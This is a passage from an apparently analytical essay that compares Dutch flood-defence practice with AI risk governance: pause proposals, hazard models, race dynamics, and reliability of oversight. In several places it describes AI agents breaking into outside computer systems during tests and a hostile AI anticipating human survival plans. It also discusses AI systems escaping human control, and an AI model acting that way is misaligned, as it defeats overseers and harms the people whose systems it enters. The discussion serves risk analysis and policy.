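Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that a large enough budget should pay for all three layers, because each layer has only so many cheap measures. In the Gelderse Vallei, one cheap dike leaves little risk for the other layers to reduce. Nobody has found an AI safeguard that is as cheap and reliable. That lack strengthens the case for resilience against AI disasters that some people would survive. But against a danger that could kill everyone whatever they did, e is close to 1 and only the earlier layers help.

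### A hazard that people build

Dutch engineers have to deal with whatever flow arrives at Lobith, whereas people decide whether and when to train the next AI model. The calls in 2026 to slow AI development depend on this difference. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) analyses several such proposals, including those of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The Project's options include a temporary pause on improving the most capable models, a rule that companies do their AI research with models nine months old, and a cap on the existential risk each company may create, for example 1% a month.

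This cap is extremely loose by Dutch standards. A risk of 1% a month adds up to about 11% a year, more than ten thousand times the Dutch limit on a person's yearly chance of dying in a flood. The cap would also apply to each company separately, and the loss would fall on everyone at once. It makes sense only as an emergency measure. The Project's worked example uses a judgement-based estimate of a 75% chance of catastrophe if companies develop AI at full speed through a period of about 18 months.

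Slowing down does not always make AI safer. Gan separates two sources of danger, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom. State hazard comes from having a system of a given capability in use and grows with time, as flood risk does. Step hazard comes from moving to a more capable system whose properties nobody knows yet. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of the same 18 months, the 75% probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of ln 4, and each source contributes half of that, or ln 2.

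If developers took twice as long to make the same progress and learned nothing more about safety, the state hazard would double, and the chance of catastrophe would rise to 87.5%. If they paused for a year at the start and kept doing safety research at the usual rate, the hazard at every later stage would fall to about 0.36 of its original level. The chance of catastrophe would be about 39%, not counting the danger during the pause. These results, newly calculated from the model's values, show that the benefit of slowing down comes from what people learn in the extra time.

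Floods are partly man-made too. People took floodplains from the rivers, drained land that then sank, and warmed the climate. And once a danger exists, stopping its cause may not remove it. In the latest version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue that if any risky technology already exists, halting technological development still carries some risk. Further development can lower the risk by producing technical solutions and making societies rich enough to spend more on safety.

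The remaining difference is who would have to act. Billions of people contribute to climate change, while a few companies build the most capable AI systems. A few companies should be easier to slow than billions of people, but these companies are competing. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most mental work. Above a certain market size, firms in the model race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Appeals to AI companies' self-interest may therefore fail, and slowing them would take rules or binding agreements.

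*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, also says that no single participant can stop the race. It suggests using AI accidents to win support for a ban on more powerful systems. The flood record is only partly encouraging. Disasters often sped up existing plans, so supporters would need to work out the details of a ban before an accident. Even then, governments might only strengthen existing safeguards, as the Dutch did with their dikes in 1995.

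### Opponents that look for gaps

Unlike water, a criminal who uses AI can search for weak places in a defence and change methods when engineers repair one. An AI system that pursues a goal its developers did not intend can do the same. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their AI agents had broken into outside organisations' computer systems during tests.

The danger is greatest when an opponent wants nobody to survive. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call this an agency risk, and point out that such an opponent could anticipate people's survival plans and act against them. A refuge from a hostile AI system might therefore fail if the system knew where it was, whereas a flood shelter in Utrecht works just as well when everyone knows its location.

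Opponents that adapt also make layers of protection less effective than they appear. If three layers each stop 90% of dangers and fail independently, only 1 danger in 1,000 gets through. But an attacker skilled enough to pass the first layer may have an even chance of passing each of the others. Then 1 in 40 gets through, 25 times as many. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, which protect best when the holes do not line up.

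Cappelen and his co-authors also argue that human oversight would have to become ever more reliable as AI systems become more powerful. One reason is the number of opportunities for failure. Suppose the yearly chance of a disaster must stay below one in a thousand. If a system could escape control on a thousand occasions a year, the chance of oversight failing on each occasion must stay below about one in a million. With a million occasions, the limit is about one in a billion. They expect practical obstacles to keep oversight from improving indefinitely.

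Public reports make it harder to hide weak dikes, but a similar list of weak points in power companies' software would also help attackers. Part of any AI review would therefore have to stay secret, which would make it harder for outsiders to check whether the government was doing its work.

Flood defence does, though, prepare engineers for an opponent in one respect. High water presses against the whole length of a dike at once, so it can break through at the weakest place, just as an attacker would try to. Dutch engineers already check dikes for piping as well as height. Testing every way a defence can fail is useful against attackers too, as long as the tests continue after each repair. Defenders can also adapt, for example by using AI to find security flaws before criminals do.

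### No record to extrapolate from

Even with about a century of measurements, Dutch engineers probably overestimated the chance of an extreme Rhine flow by a large factor. There is no comparable record of AI catastrophes, and there could never be one of human extinction because no one would survive to record it.

Today's kind of AI system has been in wide use for about four years. If the chance of catastrophe had been the same each year, four years without one would rule out only a yearly chance above 53%, with 95% confidence. Even this overstates what people know, because the systems have changed so much that the first year is weak evidence about the next.

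The available estimates are mostly judgements. Thorstad lists several for the period up to 2100. Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe at one in six, participants in a 2008 conference gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction, and the astronomer Martin Rees put the chance that civilisation collapses at 50%. These figures cover all causes, not only AI, and they describe different outcomes, so an average would mean little. The Australian Treasury lecture classes such risks as Knightian uncertainty, meaning that nobody can give them a probability as an insurer would.

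People know even less about how well safety work reduces AI risk. Van Dantzig could calculate how much higher a dike had to be to halve the probability of a flood. Gan's comparable figure for safety research is fitted to the AI Futures Project's judgements. By that figure, a company that put all its computing power into safety research would halve the danger every 2.9 months. In his scenario, the final model would be 57 times too dangerous without protection, so making it safe enough would take about 5.8 halvings, or at least 17.2 months.

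The company has at most 30 months before a rival overtakes it. If safety research were half as productive as assumed, the halvings alone would take about 34 months, and the government could not enforce both the safety limit and the deadline. Gan writes that nobody has measured how productive safety research is.

Governments can still act without good probabilities. Leigh cites the economist Charles Jones, some of whose calculations justify spending 1% of national product each year to reduce AI's existential risk, even if the benefits to future generations are ignored. This is because a small reduction in everyone's chance of dying is worth a great deal. Assuming society values a life at $5 million, cutting the risk by 1 in 10,000 is worth $500 a person, or about $4 trillion worldwide. But the calculation still depends on an estimate of how much risk the money would remove.

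Dutch adaptation pathways are more helpful here, because they start from the conditions under which a measure fails. Researchers could find out, for instance, how capable an attacking system has to be to defeat a hospital's defences, even if they disagree about the probability of a catastrophe.

### Eighteen doublings between reviews

The research organisation METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that models complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) assumed that this length doubled every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. In May, the UK's AI Security Institute reported a doubling time of 4.2 months at an 80% success rate, and Anthropic reported roughly four months in June.

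If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it would double 18 times in the six years between Delta Programme reviews, growing by a factor of about 260,000. A 16-hour limit would become about 2,000 working years. A result this large is a reason to distrust the extrapolation, and METR also considers its own measurements unreliable above 16 hours. But even the older estimate of a doubling every seven months gives about ten doublings between reviews, or more than a thousandfold increase.

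The flood hazard changes far more slowly than AI. KNMI expects the chance of flows like those of the 1990s to triple by 2050, which amounts to one doubling roughly every 15 years, so a review every six years covers less than half a doubling. To keep pace with AI to the same degree, officials would have to review AI policy about every seven weeks.

One weakness of the comparison is that task length does not measure danger. The *half-life* paper suggests that an AI agent has a roughly constant chance of failing in each minute of a task. If so, the longest task it completes 80% of the time is about a third as long as the one it completes half the time, and the longest it completes 99% of the time is about one sixty-ninth as long. A model that completes 16-hour tasks half the time would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about 14 minutes. If this pattern holds for newer systems and the length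 doubles every four months, 99% reliability at any given length comes about two years after 50%. That delay gives a hospital some time to prepare for the use of AI, but it offers less protection against attackers, who can often fail half the time and try again.

Fast progress may even reduce one part of the risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) point out in an earlier version of *Existential Risk and Growth* that faster development lowers the state hazard by leaving less time at each level of technology. The argument is less reassuring if officials need that time to learn how to control AI systems, since Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves make an exception for extreme policy failures.

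Some AI disasters could also unfold too quickly for anyone to respond. In 1995, Dutch officials had time to evacuate the river area before the Rhine peaked. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention automated share trading, where prices can change sharply before people react. They recommend contingency plans that people can carry out quickly and that the disaster cannot disable, so a plan for a power cut, for example, should not exist only on a computer.

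### One state and its land

The Dutch state can tax the people it protects, build on their behalf and compensate those who lose their land, and it did all three in the Noordwaard. AI companies, their customers and the possible victims are spread across many countries, and no government has authority over all of them.

This gives each country a reason to leave the work to others, as Leigh notes. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 billion and prevents an expected $100 billion in damage, spread across the world in proportion to population. A country with 5% of the world's people gains $5 billion, so it will not on its own pay for the safeguard, even though humanity would gain ten times the cost.

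Competition limits what even the leading country can do about AI risk. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leader is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and thinks the rival would take about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Dutch officials could take twenty years to widen their rivers without giving another country an advantage.

Waiting also makes an agreement to slow down harder to enforce. In Gan's scenario, a company's computing power doubles every six months, and half of it goes into developing more capable models. The company could do the same research with an eighth of its computing power after one year, about 3% after two, and less than 1% after three. A company or country that broke the agreement would therefore have a smaller share of its computing power to hide each year, and inspectors would have to keep getting better at finding it.

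Like countries facing AI risk, the Dutch don't control the whole of their hazard, because their large rivers flow in from abroad. But a dike at Nijmegen works whatever happens in Germany, and some AI defences are similarly independent of events abroad. For example, a power company that can operate without AI is safer wherever an attack comes from. Governments can also regulate the data centres on their own territory, which gives host countries more control over the source of the hazard than the Dutch have over the rain. But no national barrier would be enough to protect a country against a loss that allows no recovery.

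River widening has no clear counterpart in AI policy. It works because water that runs through the Noordwaard no longer raises the level at Gorinchem. Accepting fraud or sabotage in one place does not reduce it elsewhere, because a criminal who has robbed one bank can use the same AI program against the next.

Other measures resemble the Dutch practice of reserving land more closely. One of the AI Futures Project's options would reserve at least 25% of a company's computing power for published safety research. A society could also decide not to develop certain capabilities, or keep hospitals able to work without AI. These measures require giving something up now to keep options open later, as reserving land does. They may be worth having for that reason, but they do not draw danger away from other places, so the Dutch flood measure best known abroad is the one that applies least to AI.

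### Bounded and unbounded harms

The comparison works better for harms where each event does limited damage and society can recover before the next. Most fraud and many cyberattacks are of this kind, and they happen often enough for banks and insurers to estimate their likelihood and cost. A constant risk of such harms can be tolerable, and a company can compare prevention with damage reduction, as the Dutch do.

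Bernardi and colleagues suggest ways to recover from harms of this kind. Operators of vital infrastructure can keep spare systems and plans for rapid repair, and governments can compensate victims. If AI-generated material corrupts an election badly enough, the authorities can rerun it. Even with these measures, attackers would adapt and cross borders, and a review every six years would be too slow.

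Unbounded harms include extinction and any permanent loss of human control. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne also count a future where people survive but can no longer make meaningful choices about their lives. Expected yearly damage is a poor guide to such harms. Officials would need to know whether the total risk over all future years stays small, and whether anyone could still correct a mistake.

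A bounded harm can also become unbounded. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a sudden catastrophe with one that builds up through many smaller disruptions until society crosses a critical threshold. Damage can build up this way when disruptions arrive faster than society recovers. A country that needs two years to recover from a major cyberattack can recover fully between attacks ten years apart, but if they come every year, the damage from one is still there when the next arrives.

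Cotton-Barratt and colleagues warn that two global catastrophes in quick succession might cause extinction even if neither would alone. Their example of disasters combining is the deadliest accident in aviation history. A terrorist attack at one airport diverted planes to another, where crowding forced planes to taxi on the runway, and two of them collided. Flood methods can therefore help indirectly against unbounded AI risk by speeding up recovery from smaller disasters, so that fewer of them overlap.
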